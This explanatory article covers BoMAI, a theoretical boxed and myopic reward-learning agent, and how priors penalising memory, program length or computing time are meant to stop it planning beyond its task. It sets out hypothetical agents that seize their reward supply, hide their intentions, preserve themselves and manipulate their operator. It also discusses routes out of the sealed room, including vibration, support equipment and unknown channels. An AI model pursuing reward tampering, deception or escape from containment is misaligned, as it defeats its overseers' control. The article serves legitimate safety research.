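# Limiting an AI agent's planning by penalising the memory of its world-model

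## Why a reward-seeking agent might plan beyond its task

Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) is a theoretical design for an agent that learns from rewards but gains nothing by seeking power outside the room where it runs. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proposed it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) to address an old worry that a capable enough reward-learning agent would neglect its task and take control of its rewards. The most unusual part of the design is a penalty on memory. The agent plans with an internal model of its surroundings, and it assigns a lower initial probability to models that need more memory while predicting the results of its actions. Related designs penalise the length of a model's program or its computing time. Whether any of these penalties can keep an agent's plans within its task is still an open question.

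### Learning and planning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. Cohen and colleagues break the method into three steps. People set up a reward signal that expresses their satisfaction, design an algorithm that learns to pick the actions with the highest expected reward, and make sure that doing the task earns more reward than anything else the agent could do. The first two steps are engineering, but the third is a claim about every course of action the agent might ever find and, as explained below, it is the step that fails.

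Some agents plan with a world-model, which takes the history so far and a possible action and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. The agent uses the model to calculate the expected total reward of different courses of action, then follows the one with the highest total. Any program that makes such predictions can serve as a world-model, even if it doesn't resemble a map or a physics simulation.

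The agent does not know at the start which model is right. A Bayesian agent therefore keeps a large set of candidates and gives each a weight. The weight before any data is the prior, and the weight after the data is the posterior. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,P_\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,P_{\nu'}(h)}$$

Here $w(\nu)$ is the prior of world-model $\nu$, and $P_\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ assigns to the history $h$ that the agent saw. Weight shifts towards models that assign $h$ a higher probability. The model with the highest posterior is the most probable model, also called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model.

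Suppose an agent has a button, a lever and three candidate models. It presses the button twice and gets a reward of 1 each time.

| World-model | Chance that the button pays 1 | Lever pays 1 | Prior | After one reward | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | never | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.9 | always | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.3 | never | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The first update multiplies each prior by the probability that the model gave to the reward, which gives 0.27, 0.18 and 0.15, and then divides each product by their total, 0.60. Model C started as the most probable model and ends far behind. The ratio of A to B depends only on their priors, so it stays at three to two however many times the agent presses the button. The two models differ only about the lever, which the agent has never pulled.

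The two models lead to different plans. An agent that plans with only the most probable model, as BoMAI does, uses A and keeps pressing the button. If the priors of A and B were swapped, the same agent with the same experience would pull the lever at once.

An agent can also plan with all three models, averaging their predictions by weight. Its expected reward is then 0.84 for pressing the button next and 0.36 for pulling the lever, so with one step left it presses the button. But a single pull of the lever reveals whether B is right, and if it is, every later reward rises from an average of 0.9 to a certain 1. Once the agent has fifteen or more steps left, the expected gain from pulling the lever makes up for the reward it gives up.

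### AIXI and the case for seizing the reward

AIXI, the work of Marcus Hutter, is the mathematical limit of this second kind of agent. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the set-up, the agent sends out an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and every choice may depend on the whole history. AIXI's candidate models are all the computable environments. Its prior favours simple ones, with weight falling exponentially as the shortest program for an environment gets longer. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent collects more expected reward on average over all those environments, weighted by that prior, though another agent may do better in a particular one. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) therefore treats AIXI as the upper bound of a measure of machine intelligence. No computer can run AIXI, because its prior is uncomputable,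 but theorists use it to ask what a reward maximiser would do if nothing limited its learning or planning.

The answer that many of them reach is that it would take over the supply of its own reward. Cohen and his co-authors call this reward hijacking. The argument supposes an agent skilled enough to find a complicated plan and carry it out against opposition, and then needs four premises:

1. The agent maximises the reward signal itself, whatever people meant the signal to stand for.
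2. Its world-model becomes accurate about where rewards come from.
3. Some course of action open to the agent would give it control of that source.
4. The agent counts reward over a long enough future for the seizure to pay.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the first premise is more than a design mistake that a more careful engineer would avoid. Suppose people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world pleases them, and leave the agent to work out what. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased them, and no observation can refute this, because the reward arrived every time they were pleased. As with A and B, two hypotheses fit all the data but would lead the agent to act differently.

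For the second premise, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, consider AIXI. If a program with access to random bits could simulate the world, AIXI's candidate world-models include ones in which reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate the agent's beliefs. Then, by the third premise, if any policy would let the agent take over and set its reward to the maximum, AIXI finds and follows it, because all AIXI does is find the policy with the highest expected reward.

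The fourth premise gives the agent a reason to seek power, because an agent that wants maximal reward for the rest of its existence has to keep control of that reward after seizing it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the agent to a grizzly bear that realises it can simply take the fish. The paper argues that the agent has a reason to control the infrastructure that supplies its computer with electricity and spare parts. Because people might interfere, it also has a reason to hide its intentions until it is strong enough. On this account, the prospect of tampering one day already gives the agent a motive to preserve itself and to deceive. Theorists call the general pattern the instrumental convergence thesis, following Stephen Omohundro's work of 2008. It holds that an agent with almost any goal is likely to pursue power, meaning a position from which goals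 in general are easier to reach.

The inference is hard to fault if the premises are granted, so most of the room for doubt is in the premises and the assumption about the agent's skill. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would leave people no energy to live on. It explicitly assumes that an agent can gain that much power and that advanced agents would beat humans in head-to-head competition. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does not specify what kind of agent could exploit opportunities to tamper with its reward. It makes the weaker argument that people can see how tampering raises reward, so there is no principled reason why a future learning system could not see it too.

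An older survey, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), takes a milder view. It imagines AIXI as the brain of a humanoid robot and considers whether the robot would hack its own reward system, as people do with drugs. Its answer is "likely no", because death would cut the long-term reward short. This argument is reasonable for a hack that destroys the agent, but it doesn't apply to one that leaves the agent running and well defended. The survey also lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the things such a robot might do.

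### Where a remedy can break the argument

Interventions can target each premise. Work on the reward targets the first. In one design, the agent judges every possible future by its current reward function, so switching to a more generous one gains it nothing by that function's measure. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits this result to two papers by Tom Everitt and co-authors, from 2016 and 2019. Imitation learning, in which the agent copies people, uses no reward signal.

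Giving the agent a short horizon targets the fourth premise. Researchers call such an agent myopic. In the toy case, the agent that weighs all three models doesn't pull the lever if it has fewer than fifteen steps left. But myopia only removes the motive for slow schemes. An agent that plans with model B alone will pull the lever even on its last step, because B predicts a certain reward of 1 for the lever and 0.9 for the button.

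Physical confinement targets the third premise by cutting the agent off from anything it could use to reach the source of its reward. But an agent acts on what its world-model predicts, and the model may be wrong about what the confinement prevents. A commenter on the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, where Michael Cohen first presented BoMAI, praised him for distinguishing between an agent that cannot influence the outside world and one that does not believe it can. The commenter also asked whether the agent's belief might help keep it safe even if the confinement were imperfect.

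The last place to intervene is the world-model, which the second premise concerns. BoMAI combines three features. The agent maximises reward over one short episode, it runs in a sealed room that stays shut until the episode ends, and a memory penalty shapes which world-model it plans with. BoMAI leaves the first premise alone, since it is still a reward maximiser, and Cohen and colleagues present it as a defence of reinforcement learning. The room and the short episode are meant to make outside schemes useless, and the penalty is there because the agent still has to learn that they are useless.

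Curiosity could also lead an agent to seek power, independently of the argument above. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that an agent of AIXI's type can have an intrinsic motive to reach positions of control, since such positions teach it more about its environment. Cohen had already described a version of this problem in the forum comments. He wrote that the cleverer exploration rules he had considered were unsafe, because the agent would have to try killing everyone to check that this was not a cheat code. This is a larger-scale version of the fifteen-step lever experiment. To avoid this danger, BoMAI hands its exploratory episodes to a human mentor.

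### Keeping the agent ignorant, or choosing what it believes

People easily confuse two quite different ways to restrict a world-model because both can involve making models smaller.

One way to prevent an agent from planning beyond its task is to give it a world-model too small to represent the wider world, since it cannot carry out a plan it cannot represent. In the toy case, the model would leave out the lever. The forum essay *Bounded AI might be viable* similarly proposes holding a system's capabilities below a dangerous level along chosen dimensions while leaving it capable enough along others to be useful.

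However, a cap that keeps the wider world out of an agent's model may also keep out facts the agent needs for its task. Such an agent has no reason to avoid what its model leaves out. *The Veto Variable* reports that the 2016 paper by Everitt and co-authors found a similar risk in agents ignorant of self-modification, which may alter themselves out of indifference. Likewise, an agent whose model omits a lever will not plan to pull it, but may well move it by accident. It is also hard to keep a good learner ignorant. Cohen and colleagues note that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that an outside world exists without ever observing it directly.

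The other way is for the designer to use the prior to select which of several equally accurate models the agent plans with, without limiting what the agent can know about the wider world. Models A and B both remain candidates, but the prior gives B less weight. An agent that plans with A can know what the lever is made of and who installed it, but it predicts no reward from pulling the lever.

A handicap in the prior suits this job because data can overcome it only where the models disagree about what the agent sees. Suppose the prior put A at a thousandfold disadvantage to the inaccurate model C. Every rewarded press triples A's odds against C, so seven presses are enough to cancel the disadvantage. If B had the same disadvantage against A, it would last as long as the agent pressed only the button, because A and B agree about what the agent sees when it does.

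BoMAI takes this second approach. Its prior favours models in which the outside world stands still during an episode and moves on between episodes. Such a model includes the outside world, but the agent can't use it to raise the current reward. This is why the 2019 paper claims that the agent would go on doing its task "even if it became omniscient". Ignorance plays only a small part in the paper, in an informal passage about the agent's early life. According to that passage, well before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, it will probably have learned that opening the door ends the reward.

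The designer has to penalise something that the unwanted models have more of. If B needed less memory than A, a memory penalty would favour B, the wrong model. BoMAI's safety result therefore rests on the unproved assumption that accurate models of the dangerous kind need more memory than the true model does.

Cohen posted the design for criticism early in 2019, with cash prizes for the best comments by 1 April, and announced an arXiv paper on 30 May. That version used a different prior. In February 2020 he added a note to the post announcing a new prior and the assumption about memory. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) published the conference version, again titled *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence on 3 April 2020. The extended version appeared in the *IEEE Journal on Selected Areas in Information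 Theory* in 2021.

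## The sealed room and two readings of where reward comes from

BoMAI's computer stands in a sealed room with one door, and a human operator sits in the room with it. At each step the agent produces text of limited length, which appears on a screen. The operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. An automatic scorer could replace the operator on tasks that a program can mark. Cohen and colleagues include a person because nobody knows how to write a program that judges how good an argument is or how promising a research agenda is. They state that the person is not a safety measure.

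### How an episode ends

Each episode has a fixed number of steps and a time limit. The operator can press a button to leave early, but the door opens only after the computer has recorded a reward of 0 and an empty observation for every remaining step. If an episode has ten steps and the operator has given a reward of 0.7 for each of the first six, pressing the button adds four zeros and fixes the total at 4.2. The next episode begins when an operator chooses to start it, and the door then locks again.

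At the start of episode $i$, the agent takes its most probable model, $\hat\nu$, and looks for the policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest value:

$$V^{\pi}_{\hat\nu}(h_{<i}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat\nu}\left[\,\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)} \;\middle|\; h_{<i}\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of steps in an episode, $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$ of episode $i$, and $h_{<i}$ is everything the agent saw before the episode. The value is the total reward that the model predicts, on average, if the agent follows $\pi$. The sum stops at the last step of the episode, so later rewards add nothing to it, however large they are.

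The door rule gives the agent an incentive to keep the operator in the room, because opening the door turns the remaining rewards into zeros. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* suggested that the operator could enter one total reward at any time, which would remove this incentive. Cohen agreed that a single reward could end the episode.

### Why outside events cannot help the agent

Cohen and colleagues draw the setup as a causal influence diagram. Its arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects, so one variable can influence another only along a chain of arrows. The actions of episode 12, for example, reach rewards by two routes:

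- actions of episode 12 → the room during episode 12 → rewards of episode 12
- actions of episode 12 → the room during episode 12 → the outside world → the room during episode 13 → rewards of episode 13

The arrow from the room to the outside world exists only between episodes, when the operator can leave and come back. By then the computer has recorded every reward for episode 12. The 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues adds that one episode can influence the next through the outside world in arbitrarily complex ways. This doesn't matter to the agent, because the influence reaches only the rewards of later episodes, which the agent does not count.

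The outside world affects the rewards of episode 12. For example, an operator who had bad news at breakfast may mark harshly. But the news came before the episode, so none of the episode's actions can change it. An outside event is useful to the agent only if it lies on a causal chain from one of the episode's actions to one of its rewards, and the diagram has no such chain.

Suppose the agent persuades the operator to found a company that will one day buy the laboratory and set every reward to 1. The operator has to leave the room to do this, and pressing the button to leave sets the remaining rewards in episode 12 to 0. Whatever the company does afterwards can affect only later episodes, so the agent gains nothing from the scheme and may lose several steps of reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that any power the agent seeks would be inside the room, such as influence over the operator.

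The argument only requires the room to stop information from getting out. A noise from the street might reach the operator and change a reward, but the agent could not have caused the noise.

### Two models that fit the same record

The diagram describes how the world works, but the agent acts on what its world-model predicts. BoMAI starts without true beliefs and has to learn that outside schemes are useless. Cohen and colleagues explain why experience is not enough to teach it this, even though its most probable model becomes ever more accurate about the results of the actions it takes.

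The computer keeps its record of rewards in memory, which can change after an episode ends. The agent might consider tricking the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that alters the memory cell that holds a reward. Whether this would raise the agent's reward depends on what the reward is. In the given-reward model, the reward for a step is the number the operator enters. In the stored-reward model, it is the number in the computer's memory, so later tampering could raise it. An agent that plans with the stored-reward model therefore has a reason to seek power outside the room, even though it cares about only one episode. It can do so even if the room has no leaks, because the operator can carry out the plan after leaving.

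Suppose the operator enters 0.6 for a step. The table shows what each model predicts in three cases, assuming the stored-reward model predicts that any tampering plan will work.

| What happens | Memory later holds | Given-reward model predicts | Stored-reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attempts to tamper | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The agent arranges tampering and it works | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
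| The agent tries to arrange tampering and it fails | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

As long as nobody tries to tamper, both models predict every reward equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. The same was true of models A and B while the agent pressed only the button and never pulled the lever. If the stored-reward model starts with three times the weight of the given-reward model, it still has three times the weight after a million ordinary episodes. More episodes like these can rule out inaccurate models, but they cannot separate these two.

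The other two cases would distinguish the models, but neither is a safe experiment. If tampering worked, the altered record would favour the stored-reward model over the given-reward model, so the agent would have more reason to tamper again. If tampering failed, the evidence would favour the given-reward model, but only after the agent had tried to carry out a scheme in the outside world.

A commenter on the 2019 draft argued that the tie could do no lasting harm. To act on the stored-reward model, the agent must do something for which the two models predict different rewards. The stored-reward model loses weight each time it predicts wrongly, so it can mislead the agent only a finite number of times. The agent would eventually stop trying to tamper, even without a special prior.

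Cohen replied that he had wanted a result that does not depend on dangerous behaviour along the way. He described the commenter's approach as trial and error with unsafe policies. The commenter accepted that Cohen's aim was stronger but doubted that his design achieved it, because many other problems like the memory one could also cause trouble.

Cohen's reply is convincing about the aim. A promise that the agent will make only finitely many attempts is little comfort if one attempt could be catastrophic, and the commenter also assumes that the attempts fail. The doubt about other models is harder to dismiss. Cohen said he could not think of another dangerous model that might plausibly become the most probable one late in learning, but he gave this little weight because it had taken him months to notice the stored-reward model.

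Cohen and colleagues conclude that reassuring properties of a causal diagram do not guarantee reassuring behaviour. Ordinary data cannot distinguish the two models, so the prior has to favour one of them. The memory penalty is meant to lower the stored-reward model's prior weight, because that model has to compute events outside the room before it can produce the current episode's rewards.

### Whether a room can be sealed

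Cohen and colleagues describe their design for the room as elaborate but well within the budget of a nation or a large company. The operator sits in a glass box. A near-vacuum surrounds the glass, followed by a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete box. A Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks electromagnetic radiation, surrounds all of these layers. The computer is in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the hardware.

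The operator types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass. One beam serves as the door button, and blocking it disarms the explosives, lets air into the near-vacuums and unlocks the doors. If the pressure rises in either near-vacuum before the operator blocks that beam, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, with the operator inside. The authors argue that the operator's job would still be much safer than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

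The design rests on three assumptions:

1. Information can travel only by waves in matter, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
2. The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction with only a body and clothes.
3. The operator cannot control the emission of any massive particles that pass through glass.

Vibration is the hardest channel to close, because the glass box needs a solid support unless the whole apparatus is in orbit. The paper's solution relies on the limited energy that a person can produce during an episode. One part of the support would weaken any vibration, for instance by producing an opposite wave, and another would add enough random noise to mask what remained. The paper treats the more exotic channels as distractions. For example, an operator could in principle signal by moving about and blocking neutrinos, but a typical person stops about one every few years.

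Even if all this works, the design does not guarantee that nothing gets out. It limits the operator to leaking a number of bits per episode chosen by the designers, whereas the causal diagram has no arrow between the room and the outside world during an episode. A few leaked bits might still be harmless, because to raise the current reward by way of the operator, they would have to set off something outside that affected the room before the episode ended.

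A commenter on the forum post called an earlier version of the design thorough engineering, but would not trust it to hold a superintelligent AI. Cohen had said that if people discovered another way for information to travel, they could shut BoMAI down or change the room. If BoMAI discovered one first, nobody outside could read its signals because nobody would know they existed. The commenter replied that a channel can do harm even if nobody reads its signals, since it might move matter or connect with another channel that leads further out. The commenter added that equipment the room needs, such as its power supply, cooling and fresh air, could offer other ways out.

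The point about listeners is a good one, because Cohen's remark deals only with signals to people. An unknown channel with physical effects would add the kind of arrow to the diagram that the argument rules out. In another exchange, Cohen conceded that BoMAI lacks goals in the outside world if and only if the box is secure, and that without a secure box he too would consider the setup unsafe. An accurate world-model would not protect people in that case either, because learning about the leak would make the model more accurate.

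People may also deliberately remove the isolation. One commenter predicted that BoMAI's owners would have a strong incentive to disable the safety measures and run the system continuously in the real world, particularly if they had rivals. Cohen answered that operators who believed the measures were preventing human extinction would keep them, and that his algorithm adds no new pressure to take the risk. He seems right about the pressure, but his first claim assumes that everyone with access to the system shares the operators' belief.

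### Whether separate episodes could cooperate

The argument from the diagram also assumes that the agent treats each episode as separate. A commenter asked whether the agent at episode 117 might recognise that it is in a strategic situation with the agents at episodes 116 and 118, and trade rewards with them. The trade would be acausal, meaning that it needs no causal contact between the parties. If the agents at many episodes cooperated this way, they might together pursue a long-term goal even though each optimises only for its own reward.

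Suppose that in each episode the agent could give up 1 unit of reward to add 5 units to the next episode. If it did this in every episode, each would have a net gain of 4 units. The agent at episode 117 might reason that the agent at episode 116 runs the same program and so makes the same choice. Its decision to give would then be evidence that the agent at episode 116 gave too.

Cohen replied, "BoMAI is a causal decision theorist." A causal decision theorist judges an action only by its effects. When episode 117 begins, what the agent did in episode 116 is already fixed. If the agent gave up 1 unit in episode 117, the 5 units would go to an episode whose reward it doesn't count. It therefore keeps the unit, whatever it believes about the other episodes.

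A commenter then raised the concern that an agent that reasons causally may do better by creating another agent that reasons differently, and so might have an incentive to build one. Another commenter answered that BoMAI could do so only by sending a message to the operator, who would have to leave the room to build anything, which would end the episode. Cohen agreed, and suggested that the incentive may not arise if a policy can affect the world only through the actions it produces, though he warned that he had not thought about this before and could easily be wrong.

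For the idealised agent, Cohen's reply about cooperation follows from BoMAI's definition. BoMAI's planning procedure feeds possible actions into a world-model and adds up the predicted rewards of one episode. No step treats a choice as evidence about what the same program chose at another time. A trained system that only approximates BoMAI might reason differently, so its designers would need separate evidence that it does not cooperate across episodes.

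The forum discussion also considered whether an agent whose episode 117 began badly might try to have many copies of itself run that episode again with high rewards, hoping that it would turn out to be one of the copies. Cohen first replied that in BoMAI's world-models episode 117 is a single stretch of actions, observations and rewards that never happens twice. When a commenter pressed him, he accepted that one could construct a world-model in which the reward is what a randomly chosen copy of the agent receives.

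Evidence that two copies received different observations or rewards would rule that model out. Until then, it poses the same problem as the stored-reward model. Making the copies would require the operator to leave the room, so the supposed benefit depends on events after the episode. The agent has no reason to reject the model if its record contains no copies.

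## Penalising program length, computing time or memory

A prior meant to separate the given-reward model from the stored-reward model could penalise the length of a model's program, the number of steps it runs for or the memory it uses while running. The first version of BoMAI penalised both program length and computing time. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2020 replaced time with memory.

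### What each measure counts

The same programs can rank quite differently by length, computing time and memory. Suppose three programs answer whether a number below 1,000 is prime. They always give the same answers, so an observer couldn't tell from the answers which one is running. The figures are invented, and only their rough sizes matter.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps per answer | Memory cells in use |
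|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every possible divisor | 200 | 300 | 30 |
| First fills a table with all the answers, then looks them up | 300 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Has all the answers written into it | 1,200 | 10 | 10 |

A prior that penalises length favours the first program. One that penalises time per answer ranks the second and third programs equally, with the second winning if ties go to the shorter program. A prior that penalises working memory favours the third, because its answers are stored in the program itself.

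Ray Solomonoff's prior of 1964 counts length alone. A program $p$ of $|p|$ bits gets the weight $2^{-|p|}$, so each extra bit halves it. The probability of seeing some data $x$ is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $U$ is a universal machine, one that can run any program. Switching to another universal machine changes the lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, because a fixed-length program can translate programs for one machine into programs for the other. This difference matters little in the long run, but when two models fit the data equally well and differ by only a few bits, the choice of machine may determine which one is selected.

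Penalising program length looks mildly helpful for BoMAI's two models. In the May 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues wrote both in pseudocode, and the given-reward model took 9 lines while the stored-reward model took 24. They regard this as weak evidence that the given-reward model is simpler, and declined to rely on it. Their caution seems right, because both programs contain a simulation of the world that would be far longer than those few lines, and nobody knows how much a cleverer programmer could shorten either program.

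### Charging for time

Unlike Solomonoff's prior, Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior of 2002 penalises running time. It is based on a procedure that runs all programs in rounds. In round $i$, a program of $|p|$ bits may take $2^{\,i-|p|}$ steps, and its output in that round is weighted by $2^{-i}$ in addition to the usual $2^{-|p|}$. A program that needs $t$ steps therefore gets a weight of roughly $2^{-2|p|}/t$, which penalises its length twice.

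Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proposed a variant in 2016 in which length counts only once:

$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. They proved that this prior predicts well when the data come from a random process whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time. In both speed priors, a program that takes twice as long gets half the weight. Running for $10^{15}$ steps therefore lowers a program's weight as much as adding about 50 bits to its length.

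Neither prior suits BoMAI, because the agent never stops running and a model's total number of steps keeps growing. A model that takes 1,000 steps per episode has taken a billion after a million episodes, and its weight approaches zero. On the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen explained that an agent that averages over all its models handles this surprisingly well. An agent that plans with only the most probable model also does well, provided that the true model has some prior weight. If the true model has none, the guarantees fail for that agent.

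BoMAI's first design therefore penalised computing time per episode. Each candidate model had a budget of $t$ steps per episode, and its prior weight included the factor $\beta^t$. (The 2019 paper calls this budget $\ell$, which the 2020 paper uses for memory.) The factor doesn't change as episodes pass, so the true model always keeps some weight.

The penalty is also much steeper than in the older speed priors, because each further step multiplies the weight by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.999$, the penalty for a budget of $10^{15}$ steps is about 1.4 trillion bits, compared with 50 under the earlier rule. If $\beta$ is tiny, the most probable model at the start merely copies random bits to its output, because hardly anything is faster. Cohen agreed with a commenter that this would happen, and added that such a model is not dangerous. More accurate models can still overtake it, because they gain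 weight from every episode and the penalty for their slowness applies only once.

### The lookup table

The draft that Cohen first posted on the forum had a loophole. It described each world-model as a Turing machine, an abstract computer that follows a finite list of rules and reads and writes symbols on tapes. If $s$ is the string that describes the machine, the draft gave the model a weight of

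$$2^{-K(s)(1+\varepsilon)}\,\beta^{t}$$

where $K(s)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $s$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The machine paid for the steps it took during its life. The program that printed the machine's description paid for its length, but could run for as long as it liked.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calculated how much the penalty for slowness would reduce the weight of the intended model, an honest simulation of physics. He assumed that the model takes at least 1E15 steps per episode, which he considered conservative because the simulation has to include a human being for the whole episode. He also assumed that $\beta$ is below 0.999, though he thought it would have to be much lower. Under these assumptions, the penalty divides the model's weight by at least exp(1E12).

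A rival world-model can avoid nearly all of that penalty. Its program simulates the same physics in advance, computes the right prediction for every possible sequence of actions and observations in the first $N$ episodes, and outputs the description of a machine that stores these predictions in a lookup table. During an episode, the machine only has to look up the right prediction. The program is longer than the one for plain physics by a few bits, plus the bits needed to specify $N$.

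A huge number can have a short description, such as "ten to the power of ten to the power of ten". Christiano calculated that the speed penalty would have no effect until specifying $N$ took about 1E12 bits, at which point plain physics would be preferred. That point comes after BB(1E12) episodes, where BB is the busy beaver function. BB(1E12) is roughly the largest number that a program of 1E12 bits can print before it stops, and the function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

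A table of stored rewards takes no longer to consult than a table of given rewards. Once both models have become tables, a penalty on computing time can no longer separate them, so program length determines which one the agent plans with.

The limit theorem still held despite the objection, since an infinite future has room for BB(1E12) episodes, but no real agent would run long enough to benefit. Cohen accepted the point and recalled that he had thought about precomputed observations without noticing how bad the problem was before the limit is reached. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* lists the comment among its prize-winners, with an award of $90.

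### Counting states

To repair this, Cohen first suggested penalising the preparation too. Each step spent printing the machine's description would also reduce the weight, but by less than a step in an episode. He suggested $\beta = 0.9$, with 20 steps of preparation reducing the weight as much as one step in an episode.

The May 2019 paper chose a simpler way out. It dropped $K(s)$ and counted the machine's states, which are roughly the entries in its list of rules. There are $(c_1S)^{c_2S}$ machines with $S$ states, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the type of machine. Cohen and colleagues set the prior weight of a model proportional to

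$$S^{-2-\varepsilon}\,(c_1S)^{-c_2S}\,\beta^{t}$$

The middle factor is one divided by the number of machines with $S$ states. The 10-state machines therefore share a fixed amount of weight equally, and the 20-state machines share a little under a quarter of that amount.

A machine with a large table in its rules is now penalised for every entry. If each action were a text of only 12 characters, at 8 bits per character, a table with a reply to every possible first action would need about $8 \times 10^{28}$ entries. These would add far more to the penalty than the 1.4 trillion bits that the table saves. A table could be much smaller if it covered only the actions that BoMAI will take, but the rules would then have to contain a correct forecast of those actions. Christiano pointed out that they would also have to contain a forecast of the randomness in the observations.

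The paper still leaves a small loophole. It gives every model $n$ spare steps over its lifetime to set up its simulation, and a model could use them to prepare answers instead. If simulating physics takes $10^{15}$ steps per episode, $10^{18}$ spare steps would cover at most a thousand episodes, even for a model that knew which actions to prepare for. The theorem needs $n$ to be large enough for the true model to get started, but increasing $n$ also gives slow models longer before they are penalised.

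Cohen had earlier argued against this kind of measure in the same forum thread. A universal machine needs few states, and it can read a program from its random bits and run it. Such a machine behaves like a mixture of all possible models, but the design calls for planning with a single model. He said this would make one of his assumptions less plausible. When he later announced the change, he wrote that counting states made the same assumption a bit easier to assess.

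### Making foresight wasteful

A time penalty helps only if the stored-reward model is slower than the given-reward model, and it isn't obvious that it is. Both models simulate the outside world. The given-reward model has to compute what happens between episodes, because the next episode depends on it. The stored-reward model computes the same events earlier, to predict what the computer's memory will hold a year later, and it can keep the results for later episodes. If it predicts the intervening actions correctly, it does the same computation in a different order.

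The 2019 design used a drug to make the order matter. The operator left the room through an antechamber, where he had to take the drug with a fixed probability $p$ before he could go out. The drug erased his memory of the episode. World-models treated the random draw for the drug as one more action at the end of the episode, though BoMAI did not choose it.

The given-reward model produces the episode's rewards, reads the result of the draw and only then simulates what the operator does outside. The stored-reward model has to simulate beyond the draw before it can produce a reward. It must assume either that the operator will forget or that he won't, simulate a future on that basis, and go back if the assumption was wrong. Cohen and his co-authors argue that a model which might avoid this step by treating the operator's memory as irrelevant cannot be tracking how information leaves the room,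 and so gives the agent no reason to send any out.

The Useless Computation Assumption turns this intuition into a premise. It compares each stored-reward model with the fastest given-reward model. Whenever the stored-reward model expects the operator to remember and he forgets, it falls behind by at least $c_1$ steps. Whenever it makes the opposite mistake, it falls behind by at least $c_2$ steps. Because the draw is random, no method of guessing avoids mistakes in the long run, and the average loss per episode is at least

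$$\min\{\,c_1\,p,\;\; c_2\,(1-p)\,\}$$

Suppose each mistake wastes 1,000 steps and $p$ is one half. The stored-reward model then needs at least 500 more steps per episode. At $\beta = 0.99$, the time penalty favours the given-reward model by about 150 to 1. This advantage can be delayed, because a stored-reward model with the smaller budget could cover the shortfall with spare steps. With 100,000 spare steps, it could do so for 200 episodes before it ran out and stopped.

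Forum readers doubted that the work was wasted. One said that simulating what the operator would do after leaving might help a model capture how he thinks, and so predict his rewards. Cohen replied that some of the work could be useful as long as not all of it was. He had wanted to prove that the quickest way to simulate one course of events never includes simulating an incompatible one, but couldn't find a way to formalise the claim. The reader doubted that it was true in general, because in a fractal world every detail of one possible future might turn up later inside another.

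David Krueger won a prize for raising a related worry. He argued that operators imagine what will happen after the episode while they decide how to act in it, so an accurate model of the operator already contains a rough simulation of the future. Cohen answered that an operator would not imagine everything in the outside world that mattered for later episodes. That is plausible, but it makes the safety argument depend on how much of one simulation a program can reuse in another, which nobody knows how to measure. In an appendix on settings, Cohen and colleagues assumed that a model could reuse 90 per cent of the work, and called this assumption very cautious. They then estimated the slowdown at one fortieth of the computing that a model does between episodes.

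The drug also had a practical drawback. Cohen and his co-authors suggested sending in an expert to ask for a cancer research agenda. They also recommended setting $p$ to one half, which separates the two kinds of model best, so half of these experts would leave with no memory of the answer.

### The No Grue Assumption

The memory penalty deals with the stored-reward model and similar models, but not with a model that makes sensible predictions for every action the agent has tried and strange ones for the rest. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a puzzle of this kind. A thing is grue if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", so the puzzle is why we should expect the next one to be green.

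Under the No Grue Assumption, a model that switches between two procedures, depending on the date or the actions, has a lower prior weight than a model that uses one of them throughout. The rationale is that a machine needs extra states to decide when to switch. In the forum discussion of the earlier version, Cohen added that checking whether to switch takes time even in the rare cases where the check doesn't lengthen the program.

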